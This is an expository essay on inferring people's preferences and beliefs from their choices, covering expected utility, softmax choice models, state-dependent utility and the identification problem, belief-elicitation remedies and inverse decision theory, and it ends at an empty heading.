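# Inferring what people prefer when they are uncertain, hedge their bets or seek information

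## Choices, beliefs and the observer's problem

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and psychologists study how ordinary people infer one another's preferences. Programmers also build preference inference into software. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a social network that uses past behaviour to decide which stories and advertisements to show. The usual assumption is that people make choices that seem more or less sensible to them. But what seems sensible to someone depends on what they believe about the world as well as what they want, and an observer sees neither directly. A woman who leaves home with an umbrella on a dry morning may hate getting wet, or she may not mind much but feel sure that it will rain.

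### Expected utility

Most work on the problem models the person using expected utility theory, which splits a decision into acts, states and outcomes. An act is an option the person can choose. A state is a way the world might be that matters to the choice but is outside the person's control. An outcome is the result of an act in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are being wet, dry but encumbered, or dry and unencumbered.

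Two sets of numbers complete the picture. A credence is the probability that the person gives to a state, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly so). A utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome. Utility need not mean pleasure or self-interest. Schwarz, in the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses the word for everything that motivates someone, from bodily cravings to moral principles. The expected utility of an act A is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the person's credences in the states:

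EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

Here Cr(S₁) is the credence in state S₁, and U(O₁) is the utility of A's outcome in that state. The theory's rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The rule can favour an act that turns out worse in the most likely state. In an example from Schwarz, someone finds a mushroom and has credence 0.8 that it is delicious and 0.2 that it is a death cap. Eating a delicious one has utility +1, dying has −100 and staying hungry has −1. The expected utility of eating is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−100) = −19.2, against −1 for staying hungry, so the rule favours not eating. An observer who inferred from the refusal that this person dislikes mushrooms would be wrong.

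In the umbrella case, walking dry without an umbrella has utility 0. Carrying an umbrella lowers utility by k, whatever the weather, and getting wet lowers it by w. If the person's credence in rain is p, carrying the umbrella has expected utility −k and leaving it at home has expected utility −p·w. So the person carries it when p·w is at least k.

Ranking the outcomes does not settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two walkers who both have credence 0.6 in rain and who both rank dry and free above dry and encumbered, and that above wet. One gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and should take the umbrella (expected utility 5 against 4). The other gives them 8, 4 and 2, and should leave it (4 against 4.4). Compared with being dry and free, getting wet (w) is twice as bad as carrying the umbrella (k) for the first walker, but only one and a half times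 as bad for the second. Since their credence in rain is the same, the choice depends on this ratio, w/k. The separate sizes of w and k have no meaning, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice.

### What a choice can show

Suppose someone carries an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain and leaves it at home when the forecast gives 10%. Let w be how much they dislike getting wet and k how much they dislike carrying the umbrella. If they believe the forecasts, 0.3·w is at least k and 0.1·w is less than k, so w/k lies between 3.33 and 10. Observing their choices at 15% or 20% would narrow the range.

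This estimate depends on the assumption that the person believes the forecasts. Suppose instead that the person thinks forecasters always understate the danger, and reads 30% as 60% and 10% as 20%. The same two choices then imply that w/k is between 1.67 and 5. Doubling the credences halves the estimate of how much the person minds getting wet, and we can't tell from the behaviour which account is correct. The same trade-off between beliefs and utilities arises in many other kinds of choice.

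The same choice can reflect different desires, depending on what the person believed. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. An observer cannot tell which from the act alone and needs outside information. If the observer already knows that Ben hates anchovies, for example, a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

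Some economists have hoped to avoid the difficulty by defining preference as choice. In work that began in 1938, Paul Samuelson showed that if a person's choices among bundles of goods are consistent enough, an economist can construct a complete ranking from them without mentioning anything in the person's head. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman (2023) argues that such a ranking is not a ranking of preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, and he could in fact have eloped with her, so on Samuelson's approach he preferred death to eloping, which is absurd.

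Hausman also mentions an example from outside tragedy, in which economists used what Kenyan households would pay to protect their water sources to derive what parents would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. This inference works only if the parents believe that protecting the water reduces diarrhoea, and the result depends on how large they think the reduction is.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers one defence of Samuelson's approach, in which a person's beliefs determine what they chose. On this account, Ben chose "a can that he takes to be tuna", so his choice matches his preference. Hausman replies that nobody can then observe a choice without knowing the person's beliefs. That seems right, because an observer who needed Ben's beliefs to infer his preference now needs them to identify his choice. Hausman does not object to economists using "revealed preference" loosely, to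 mean inferring preferences from market data with the help of assumptions about belief. Economists often leave those assumptions unstated because they tend to model situations in which people's beliefs match the facts.

### Three different probabilities

When an analysis includes beliefs, it is easy to mix up whose they are. The umbrella case involves at least three probabilities.

- **The person's credence in rain.** This is the p in p·w, and the only one of the three that enters the person's expected utility.
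- **The observer's own credence in rain.** The observer may have looked at the rain radar and feel nearly certain that the day will stay dry.
- **The observer's credence about what the person believes.** The observer may think, say, that the person probably saw the morning forecast and so has a p near 0.3, but possibly saw a gloomier one and has a p near 0.6.

An observer who sees on the radar that there is almost no chance of rain, and uses that figure instead of p, the umbrella carrier's own estimate, will conclude that the carrier has an extreme dislike of getting wet. The observer's view of the weather can still help in guessing p, since two people under the same sky often believe similar things.

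Evans and colleagues work through a case in which an observer tries to infer a person's preferences without knowing what the person believes. The person takes a roundabout route across a small map and ends up at a vegetarian café. The observer knows that a noodle shop on the map is closed, but not whether the person knows it. If the person was confident that the shop was open, the detour is best explained as an attempt to get noodles, which suggests a strong liking for them. If the person did not think it was open, the detour is no evidence about noodles either way. The observer therefore has to weigh each explanation by how likely the person was to hold the belief it assumes.

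### Basic and instrumental preferences

Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), distinguishes basic (or intrinsic) preferences, which are for something in itself, from instrumental (or derived) ones, which are for something because of what it leads to. Schwarz gives the example of wanting a hammer to hang a picture, a desire that lasts only as long as the person believes the hammer will work.

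De Font-Reaulx offers a formula for how the two kinds fit together. The value of a thing is its value in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value. The formula fits the umbrella exactly. Carrying one has a value of −k in itself, and it removes a chance p of a loss of w, so its total value is p·w − k. When the forecast improves, the wish to carry an umbrella disappears although the person minds rain as much as ever. (Minding rain may itself be instrumental, if the real worry is a good suit. How far down to dig depends on what the observer needs to predict.)

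An observer who misses this structure will make bad predictions. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A program that explains behaviour by inferring what a person finds rewarding could conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated. It would then have no reason to expect her to avoid flu in other ways, or to skip the injection if she learned that she was already immune. A plain list of utilities has the same problem, because it can show that she values both the vaccine and being free of flu, but not that she values the vaccine as a way to avoid flu.

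When a person has mistaken beliefs, the observer must also decide which preference to infer. Evans distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, which are roughly those the person would have with accurate information. Ben reaches for the can in front of him, but if he were informed he would take the one beside it. A shop assistant who wants to help Ben should probably act on his informed preference, while his actual preference is a better guide to what he will do next, before anyone corrects him.

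### Working backwards from choice to preference

People also slip, dither and act on whims, so a strict rule of maximising is too brittle for inference: a single odd choice would rule out every preference that does not fit it. The common remedy is softmax choice, a model in which better acts are chosen more often but not always. In the version that Evans and colleagues use, the probability of an act is proportional to exp(α · EU), where α sets how reliably the person picks the better act. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows without limit it approaches perfect maximising. For the umbrella this gives

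P(carry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(p·w − k)))

which is one half when p·w equals k, and rises as rain becomes likelier or more unpleasant.

The observer then runs the model in reverse with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(utilities, credences, α | choice) ∝ P(choice | utilities, credences, α) · P(utilities, credences, α)

The last term is what the observer thought before seeing the choice. The term before it comes from the softmax model. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer scales the results to add up to 1.

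As an example of the rule, suppose that k is 1 and that the observer thinks w/k is either 2 or 5 and the person's credence in rain is either 0.3 or 0.6, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The observer then sees the person carry the umbrella.

| w/k | Person's credence in rain | p·w − k | Carries, if a strict maximiser | Chance of carrying, softmax with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
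| 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | no | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | yes | 0.88 |

If the person is a strict maximiser, three combinations remain possible and w/k is 5 in two of them, so the probability of the stronger dislike of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It would have risen to 1 if the observer had known that the person's credence was 0.3, and stayed at 1/2 if the observer had known that the credence was 0.6. With softmax choice, the probability rises to about 0.61, because even a person who minds rain little and does not expect it might pick up an umbrella. The observer also becomes more confident that the person expected rain.

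How much a choice reveals about a person's preferences depends on what they gave up. Jern, in the textbook chapter *Social cognition*, compares Rue, who takes a peach, an apple and an orange over a banana, with Jules, who takes a single peach over an apple, an orange and a banana. If each piece of fruit had a utility of 1 for both of them, softmax choice would give Rue's pick a probability of 0.881 and Jules's 0.119. If a peach instead had a utility of 4, the probabilities would be 0.993 and 0.731. Rue's choice is likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence of a preference for peaches. Jules's choice is stronger evidence because it is about six times as probable with the higher utility, though the model also allows that Jules chose by mistake.

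Softmax noise models mistaken beliefs poorly, however, because random errors average out over many choices, while a person with a false belief errs the same way every time. Evans and colleagues warn that an observer who treats a persistent error as noise may conclude that the person never wanted the neglected option. They instead include the person's beliefs in the model as unknowns, alongside the utilities. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, take the same approach to people who plan a route step by step.

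### Where "chosen means preferred" breaks down

A simple reading of a choice can be wrong even when the person makes no mistake. For example, a hedge gives up some of the best result in one state to do better in another. Schwarz describes ten miners trapped together by rising water in one of two shafts. A rescuer who does not know which shaft they are in can block one shaft, which saves all ten if the guess is right and kills all ten if it is wrong. If the rescuer blocks neither, exactly one miner dies. For a rescuer who only wants as few deaths as possible, blocking neither is the best act whenever their credence in each shaft is between 0.1 and 0.9. This choice doesn't show that the rescuer wanted one miner to die, even though blocking the correct shaft would have saved everyone in either state.

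Gathering information also misleads observers. Someone who phones a friend across town to ask about the weather spends time on a call they may not want for its own sake. If the weather is their only reason for calling, the call shows that they are unsure and that at least one possible answer would change whether they take the umbrella. The call alone doesn't show which choice they currently favour.

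Some people also have no single credence for the observer to find. Suppose that getting wet is five times as bad for someone as carrying an umbrella, so carrying it is the better choice if their credence in rain is above 0.2. If they can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4, part of that range favours carrying the umbrella and part favours leaving it. According to Schwarz, a popular view is that either choice is then acceptable. If so, a person who takes the umbrella need not have preferred taking it or been indifferent between taking it and leaving it.

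## Why choices alone do not separate probabilities from values

The umbrella calculations so far have assumed that an umbrella is equally annoying to carry in rain and in sunshine. Without that assumption, an observer can attribute almost any credences to the person and still account for every choice. Economists call this the identification problem. It arises from state-dependent utility, where the same outcome has different utilities in different states.

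### The rescaling result

Let p(s) be the person's credence in state s, and let u(x, s) be the utility of outcome x when s is the true state. If act f gives outcome f(s) in state s, its expected utility is the sum of p(s) · u(f(s), s) over all the states. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), as long as q(s) is above zero wherever p(s) is, and define new utilities:

v(x, s) = [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x, s)

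In each state, q(s) · v(x, s) equals p(s) · u(x, s), because the q(s) cancels. Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before. A person with credences q and utilities v makes the same choices as a person with credences p and utilities u, so the observer can't tell them apart by collecting more choices. Modelling the choices as noisy doesn't help, because under softmax choice the probability of each act depends only on the expected utilities and the reliability parameter α, and neither has changed.

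A person has a credence of 0.3 in rain, and loses k by carrying an umbrella and w by getting wet. An observer who assumes a credence of 0.5 must multiply the person's utilities by 0.6 in rain and 1.4 in dry weather to keep the expected losses the same. The loss from carrying the umbrella is then 0.6k if it rains and 1.4k if it doesn't, which still averages to k. The expected loss from leaving it at home is half of 0.6w, which is still 0.3w. The rescaled utilities describe someone who thinks rain is as likely as not and finds carrying an umbrella more than twice as annoying on a dry day as on a wet one. Both descriptions imply the same choice between taking the umbrella and leaving it, so that choice cannot show which is correct.

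The same trick works for any number of states. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could give the same uniform credences to everyone who maximises expected utility, however differently they behave. So if a model lets utility vary with the state, its success in fitting choices is no evidence that people really have uniform credences. (An observer who assumes uniform credences and also holds utility constant across states can make serious errors.)

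A person's choices do not even show which states of the world they consider impossible. Someone who would pay nothing for a bet that pays out only if the world ends tomorrow may think that it can't end then, or may see no use for the money if it does. Baccelli shows that a state with zero probability affects choices in the same way as a state in which every outcome has the same utility.

The choices still reveal much about what the person wants within each state that affects their choices. Rescaling multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number, so it preserves the ranking of outcomes there, the relative sizes of the gaps between them and the person's attitude to risk. The choices do not determine how much a gain in one state matters compared with the same gain in another. Baccelli notes that most decision theorists ask no more of a measure of utility than what rescaling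 preserves, and that choices therefore essentially identify desires but leave beliefs almost entirely open.

### A wife's insurance

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example in which the missing comparison matters. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, has left a man paralysed, and it is unclear whether he will recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it means she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't.

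Suppose that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, but that a dollar is worth g₁ to her if he recovers and g₂ if he doesn't. If her credence in his recovery is p, her indifference means that

p · 10,000 · g₁ = (1 − p) · 90,000 · g₂

and therefore g₁/g₂ = 9(1 − p)/p. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation.

| Credence that he will recover | Value of a dollar if he recovers, relative to its value if he doesn't |
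|---|---|
| 99% | 1/11 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 10% | 81 |

The usual assumption that a dollar is worth the same to the wife whether or not her husband is well gives a probability of 90%. But if she wants money mainly to enjoy with him when he is well, she is less hopeful than that, and if she expects to need it for his care, she is more hopeful.

The observer can use any row of the table to predict which policies she buys. Which row is correct matters when the observer wants her credence for another purpose, such as guessing whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of an investor who asks what a property expert believes about future house prices. The investor wants to use the belief in a different decision and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house. Researchers who study political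 polarisation have a similar interest. If Democrats and Republicans bet differently on an election, they may disagree about who will win, or money may be worth more to them when their own side wins.

### Where unique probabilities come from

Decision theory's best-known theorem derives unique credences from preferences, but only by considering just those utility functions that are the same in every state. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, the person maximises expected utility for exactly one set of credences and one such utility function, apart from the choice of scale. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proved a similar theorem in 1963, with the same restriction, by letting acts lead to lotteries with known odds, such as spins of a roulette wheel. Without the restriction, rescaling the utilities in each state lets other credences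 fit the same preferences. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply.

Savage's axioms do not separate the wife's credences from her values, although two of them may appear to. One requires that a person who prefers one outcome to another prefers it in every state they consider possible. The other requires that which event a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The wife satisfies both, since she always prefers more money and would favour the same side of a bet for $10 as for $10,000. But neither axiom requires an extra dollar to matter equally to her in both states. The only choice that would compare its value across the states is between a bet on her husband's recovery and a bet against it, and that choice also depends on her credence.

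Tsakas blames some of the confusion on terminology. The axioms guarantee state-independent preferences, but this means only that some state-independent utility function fits the choices, not that it is the true one. Sometimes no such function fits. If the wife would take risks with money when her husband is well but is neutral about risk when he isn't, no single utility function for money can describe her in both states, so the observer has no default answer.

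Frank Ramsey's method, which is older than Savage's, has the same problem. Ramsey looked for an event that the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose one bet gives the person a car if the event happens and a boat if it doesn't, a second bet swaps the prizes, and the person is indifferent between the two bets. If the same holds for any two prizes, Ramsey would conclude that the person's credence in the event is 1/2. But Baccelli shows that the indifference also fits a credence of 1/3, if prizes are worth twice as much to the person when the event happens. Ramsey's method works only if the observer already knows that the event doesn't change what the prizes are worth to the person.

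Even for money, where it seems natural, assuming state-independent utility can lead to different credences depending on the currency. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example in which the states are exchange rates between dollars and yen. In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. Someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar if the rate is 100 and a ticket that pays a dollar if it is 200. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, this person's credence in each state is 1/2. In yen, however, the first ticket pays 100 and the second pays 200. If a yen has the same utility in both states, the person must think the first state twice as likely as the second, with credences of 2/3 and 1/3.

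A dollar and a yen cannot both have constant utility here, because their exchange rate changes. The person's choices satisfy Savage's axioms whichever currency the observer treats as constant. It is probably better to treat the dollar as constant for someone who will spend the money in Ohio, and the yen for someone who will spend it in Osaka. But the observer then relies on knowing how useful each currency will be to the person in each state of the world, which preferences among the tickets do not reveal.

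Aumann raised this problem with Savage in a letter, using a story much like the one about the wife. In his reply, which Tsakas quotes, Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### What the remedies assume

Observers can try to get around the problem by asking people how likely they think each outcome is. Several economists have instead looked for another kind of choice about which the rival descriptions make different predictions.

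One option is to ask what people would choose if the probabilities were different. Wakker (1987) reports in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* that Karni, Schmeidler and Vind showed in 1983 how to recover unique credences from such preferences. Suppose the wife imagines that her husband's chance of recovery is known to be 50%, and says she would then risk losing $10,000 if he recovers only in return for at least $810,000 if he doesn't. Since the imagined odds are even, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her real indifference to the insurance then implies a credence of 10%. The method assumes that she can set aside her beliefs and that she would value money the same way in the imagined case as in the real one. She will never face the imagined bet, so her behaviour cannot confirm her answer.

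Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that observers could use situations in which people influence which state comes about. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose that the wife can help her husband with exercises, and that how much she helps depends on which bets she holds. Under one bet her credence in his recovery is 1/4, and under another it is 1/2. To rescale these credences, the observer must divide her credence in recovery by some number a, divide her credence in continued paralysis by some number b, and multiply the utilities in those states by a and b. If the value of money in each state does not depend on which bet she holds, a and b must be the same for both bets. The new credences also have to add up to 1 each time:

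(1/4)/a + (3/4)/b = 1

(1/2)/a + (1/2)/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, which leaves the original description unchanged, so there is no rival description. With a single set of credences, there would be only one equation, with infinitely many solutions. Baccelli proves more generally that there are no rival descriptions if the person's credences under different acts give as many independent equations as there are states.

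The proof needs strong assumptions. Influencing the state must be equally burdensome for the person whatever they do, which is hard to believe of helping a paralysed man to exercise. The observer must also assume that the value of an outcome in a given state does not depend on the act that led to it. Baccelli argues that this is weaker than assuming state-independent utility, but choices cannot confirm it either. He also shows that the person need not actually influence the state, because the same mathematics covers some people who do not maximise expected utility, such as those who hold several probability assignments and judge each act by the least favourable one. Choices still do not separate probabilities from values for expected-utility maximisers who cannot affect the state.

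Tsakas proposes a method that does not require the wife to influence anything. The observer introduces a proxy, a second uncertain event that is connected with the first but in which she has no stake once the first is settled. Suppose her husband enters a trial that gives him an equal chance of getting a promising drug or a placebo. The observer offers the wife two sets of bets on which one he got, one that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each set, his health is the same whether she wins or loses, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way.

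Suppose her bets show that she gives a probability of 0.8 to his having received the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he received it is 0.5, because she knows how the trial works. If r is her credence that he will recover, then

r · 0.8 + (1 − r) · 0.4 = 0.5

and r is 0.25. That is her credence with the trial under way, when he might be getting a useful drug. Her credence that he both gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 · 0.2, or 0.05. Since the chance of the placebo is 0.5, her credence in his recovery if he gets it is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. The placebo has no effect, so this is also what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. By the earlier equation, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

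If no trial is available, the observer can use a different proxy. In another of Tsakas's examples, a doctor has predicted that the husband will recover, but the wife knows there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions mean nothing. The proxy could also be a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they are studying with a more plausible one about a variable they have chosen. The observer can choose a proxy after learning what the person cares about, which is an advantage over assuming state-independent utility from the start.

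The method still depends on assumptions about the proxy, which choices can sometimes refute but never confirm. Once the wife knows how her husband is, she must not care whether he took the drug, so the drug must have no side effects that worry her. She must also believe the official odds. Suppose she gives the same answers of 0.8 and 0.4 but suspects the doctors favour her husband, and so thinks he has a 60% chance of getting the drug. Her credence in his recovery on the placebo is then 25%, but an observer who used the official 50% chance of his getting the drug would wrongly report 10%.

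Jay Lu's 2019 method uses the choices people make after receiving new information. Those choices alone don't separate probabilities from values, because Bayes' rule multiplies both the original and the rescaled credence in each state by how likely the news is in that state. Both descriptions therefore still predict the same choices, but they predict different frequencies for the news.

Suppose a doctor tests every patient with a certain complaint and operates when the test is positive. The test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of the others. If the doctor's credence that a new patient has the disease is 10%, the doctor should expect 36% of tests to be positive (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.3). If the credence is 50%, the doctor should expect 60%. The observer can therefore work out the doctor's credence from how often the doctor operates, provided this credence matches the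 true share of patients with the disease. A doctor who greatly overestimated how common the disease is would still see positive tests at the true rate, so the observer would wrongly infer that the doctor's belief was accurate. Tsakas considers Lu's approach very promising, but notes that it may need a lot of data because the observer has to measure how often people make each choice.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) uses choices made after receiving private information to separate two other things that a single kind of choice cannot distinguish. In its example, a physician must decide whether to make an experimental treatment available alongside two existing ones. A diagnostic report will sometimes favour the new treatment, so offering it raises the average result from 6 to 6.5 on a utility scale. Offering it also raises the best result achievable with hindsight from 8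 to 10, which gives critics more to complain about. A physician who gives enough weight to such complaints will leave the new treatment out.

An observer who sees only which treatments the physician makes available cannot tell how good the physician's private information is or how much the physician fears criticism, because better information and greater fear can offset each other. But fear of criticism does not affect which of the available treatments the physician later picks, so the observer can infer the private information from those choices and then work out the fear. Cheung and Wang assume that utility is the same in every state, so their result would not help with the wife's insurance.

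### Estimates from a realistic number of choices

Even when utility does not depend on the state, a realistic set of choices may provide little information about beliefs and utilities separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) studied how well an observer can estimate both, along with α, the softmax parameter. The study first used simulated agents, whose true values were known. Each agent formed probabilities from the features of its options, and the utilities of the worst and best outcomes were 0 and 1. The only unknowns were α, the rule that turned features into probabilities, and the utilities of the other outcomes.

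Choices under uncertainty were enough to estimate α well. The 90% interval for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, exactly the expected number, though the intervals were wider for agents with a high α. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were much less precise, and their errors tended to be correlated, because choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility. A change in beliefs can therefore offset a change in utilities, as in the rescaling result, but here only approximately.

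Choices between lotteries with stated odds should reveal the agent's utilities directly, because the agent doesn't need to form beliefs about the odds. Helzner proves that enough sufficiently varied lotteries identify the utilities in principle. In the simulations, however, replacing some of the uncertain choices with lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. The lotteries also improved the estimate of α no more than the same number of extra uncertain choices would have. Lotteries designed to be more informative might do better, but Helzner leaves that for future work.

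Helzner then applied the method to two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns with partly unknown contents. Helzner varied the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more or less random, and found an effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results for the other two were inconclusive. An observer can therefore use the method to compare how reliably a model maximises expected utility under different settings, but could learn that a model does so quite reliably without learning much about what it believes or values.

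### Is one description true of the person?

Suppose an observer knows every choice the wife would make about insurance and bets but has none of the extra evidence that the remedies require. Is there still a fact about whether her credence is 90% or 10%? In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, an undated draft, Elliott distinguishes two answers. Constructivists think preferences are fundamental and credences only describe patterns in them, so any description that fits the preferences is as good as any other. Realists think credences are psychological states in their own right, which help cause the preferences.

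In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000, online 2022), the philosopher Lyle Zynda raises a difficulty for realists that does not involve state-dependent utility. Zynda shows that preferences which fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In Elliott's version of the example, the observer replaces every credence p with 9p + 1, so the numbers run from 1 to 10. The observer also changes the rule for valuing acts, multiplying each outcome's utility by the new number and then subtracting the utility once. The total is always nine times the ordinary expected utility, so every preference stays the same. If the person's credences are real, it seems that something ought to make one set of numbers correct.

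Zynda answered that only what all such descriptions have in common is real. Philosophers have generally taken this to mean that people are more confident of some things than of others, but that there is no fact about how much more. Elliott thinks this gives up too much, and compares credence with length. If two rods are laid end to end, their lengths in metres add up. Someone could instead measure each rod by 10 raised to the power of its length in metres, and then the numbers would multiply. The two scales do not share the property of adding up, but nobody would conclude that only the ranking of the rods by length is real, since both scales express the same facts in different ways.

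Elliott therefore proposes a test for whether two descriptions of a person are equivalent. Roughly, one rule must translate every credence and another every utility, and the two rules must work independently. Zynda's example passes because 9p + 1 translates every credence and the utilities stay the same. Rescaling fails, as the wife's case shows. If money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, the utility of $10,000 is a single number. After rescaling, it is a different number in each state, and no rule can turn one number into two. Elliott takes the rescaled description to be of someone with a different psychology but the same preferences.

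The test spells out what realists should say, but it would not persuade a constructivist, who doesn't accept that there is a separate psychology to describe. Constructivism is hard to believe in the wife's case, though. If her husband stays paralysed, she will be astonished if her credence in his recovery was 90%, but not if it was 10%. A constructivist has to say that this difference has nothing to do with her beliefs, provided she would buy the same insurance either way. If realists are right, an observer could fit all her choices with a credence of 50% and still be wrong about what she believes.

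## Whose probabilities the observer should use

An observer who needs a person's credences to infer their values can either try to find out what the person believed, or use the true frequencies and hope the person knew them. The two approaches can give very different answers.

Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose chance of having a disease is at least 10%, and no others. At exactly 10%, the doctor must be indifferent between treating and not treating. Let M be the harm of missing a case and N the harm of a needless treatment, each compared with the right decision for that patient. Then 0.1 · M = 0.9 · N, so a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment. In general, a threshold of t implies that M/N = (1 − t)/t.

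But perhaps the 10% comes from hospital records, and the doctor believed these borderline patients had a 20% chance of disease. The ratio is then 0.8/0.2, or four. An observer who relies on the records will overstate the doctor's concern about missed cases by more than a factor of two.

### Inverse decision theory

Inverse decision theory studies how to infer such trade-offs from observed yes-or-no decisions. Kalatu Davies, Richard Swartz and others introduced it in 2005 and 2006 to analyse doctors' treatment decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions an observer needs to see. Their main example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

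The doctor's preferences take the form of a loss function, which gives a number for how bad each combination of decision and truth is. Suppose treatment has a loss of 2 whether or not the patient is having a heart attack, missing a heart attack has a loss of 20, and sending a healthy patient home has a loss of 0. Only two differences affect the doctor's decisions. Treating a healthy patient adds a loss of 2, and failing to treat an ill one adds 18. Laidlaw and Russell rescale these two numbers to add up to 1, which leaves a single unknown:

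c = (extra loss from a needless treatment) / (extra loss from a needless treatment + extra loss from a missed case)

Here c is 2/20, or 0.1. They assume the right decision is always better than the wrong one, so c lies between 0 and 1.

If q is the probability of a heart attack given everything in the patient's file, the expected loss is (1 − q) · c from treating and q · (1 − c) from not treating. Treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c. So c is also the doctor's threshold, and the observer can estimate it by calculating q for each patient and finding where the decisions switch.

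How precisely the observer can do this depends on how many patients have a risk close to c. Suppose the chance that a patient's risk falls within ε above c is at least p · ε, and the same is true just below c. The estimate will then be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions is at least

log(2/δ) / (p · ε)

where log is the natural logarithm. With this many decisions, the record will very probably include one treated patient just above the threshold and one untreated patient just below it, and c must lie between them.

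For example, if patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95% probability. For a doctor with c = 0.1, the estimated ratio of harms would lie between about 7.3 and 11.5. If patients near the threshold were a tenth as common, the observer would need 1,845 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method can lower the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

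### Why uncertain cases reveal more

If every patient is either certainly ill or certainly healthy, the doctor treats the ill ones whatever the value of c, so an observer cannot infer c from these decisions. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, nobody would quarantine a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly reliable test. But people may disagree about a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result, and their decisions show how they weigh public health against freedom of movement.

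This result surprised the field a little, because researchers who had tried to infer preferences from people acting on partial information expected the uncertainty to make a hard problem harder. But uncertainty alone is not enough to give the observer a precise estimate of c. If every patient has a risk between 40% and 60%, a doctor with c = 0.1 treats them all, and the observer learns only that c is no higher than about 0.4.

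Uncertain cases also help when the doctor makes systematic mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell model such a doctor as choosing the best rule from a limited set, such as rules that use only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which readings the doctor uses, they can calculate each patient's risk from those readings alone and look for a threshold in that risk. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same, provided raising c only ever turns treatments into refusals.

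Suppose a patient's blood pressure and heart rate suggest a 30% risk, but a heart trace in the file lowers it to 2%, and the doctor treats the patient. An observer who assumes the doctor used the whole file will conclude that the doctor considers a missed case at least 49 times as bad as a needless treatment. If the doctor ignored the trace, the decision implies only that the doctor considers a missed case at least 2.3 times as bad.

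When the observer doesn't know which readings the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions rather than twice as many. The proof also needs a smoothness condition, which is roughly that a mistaken account of the doctor's method must not fit the doctor's decisions much better than it would fit those of a doctor with a different c. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where this condition fails and the observer cannot identify c at all.

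### What the method assumes about beliefs

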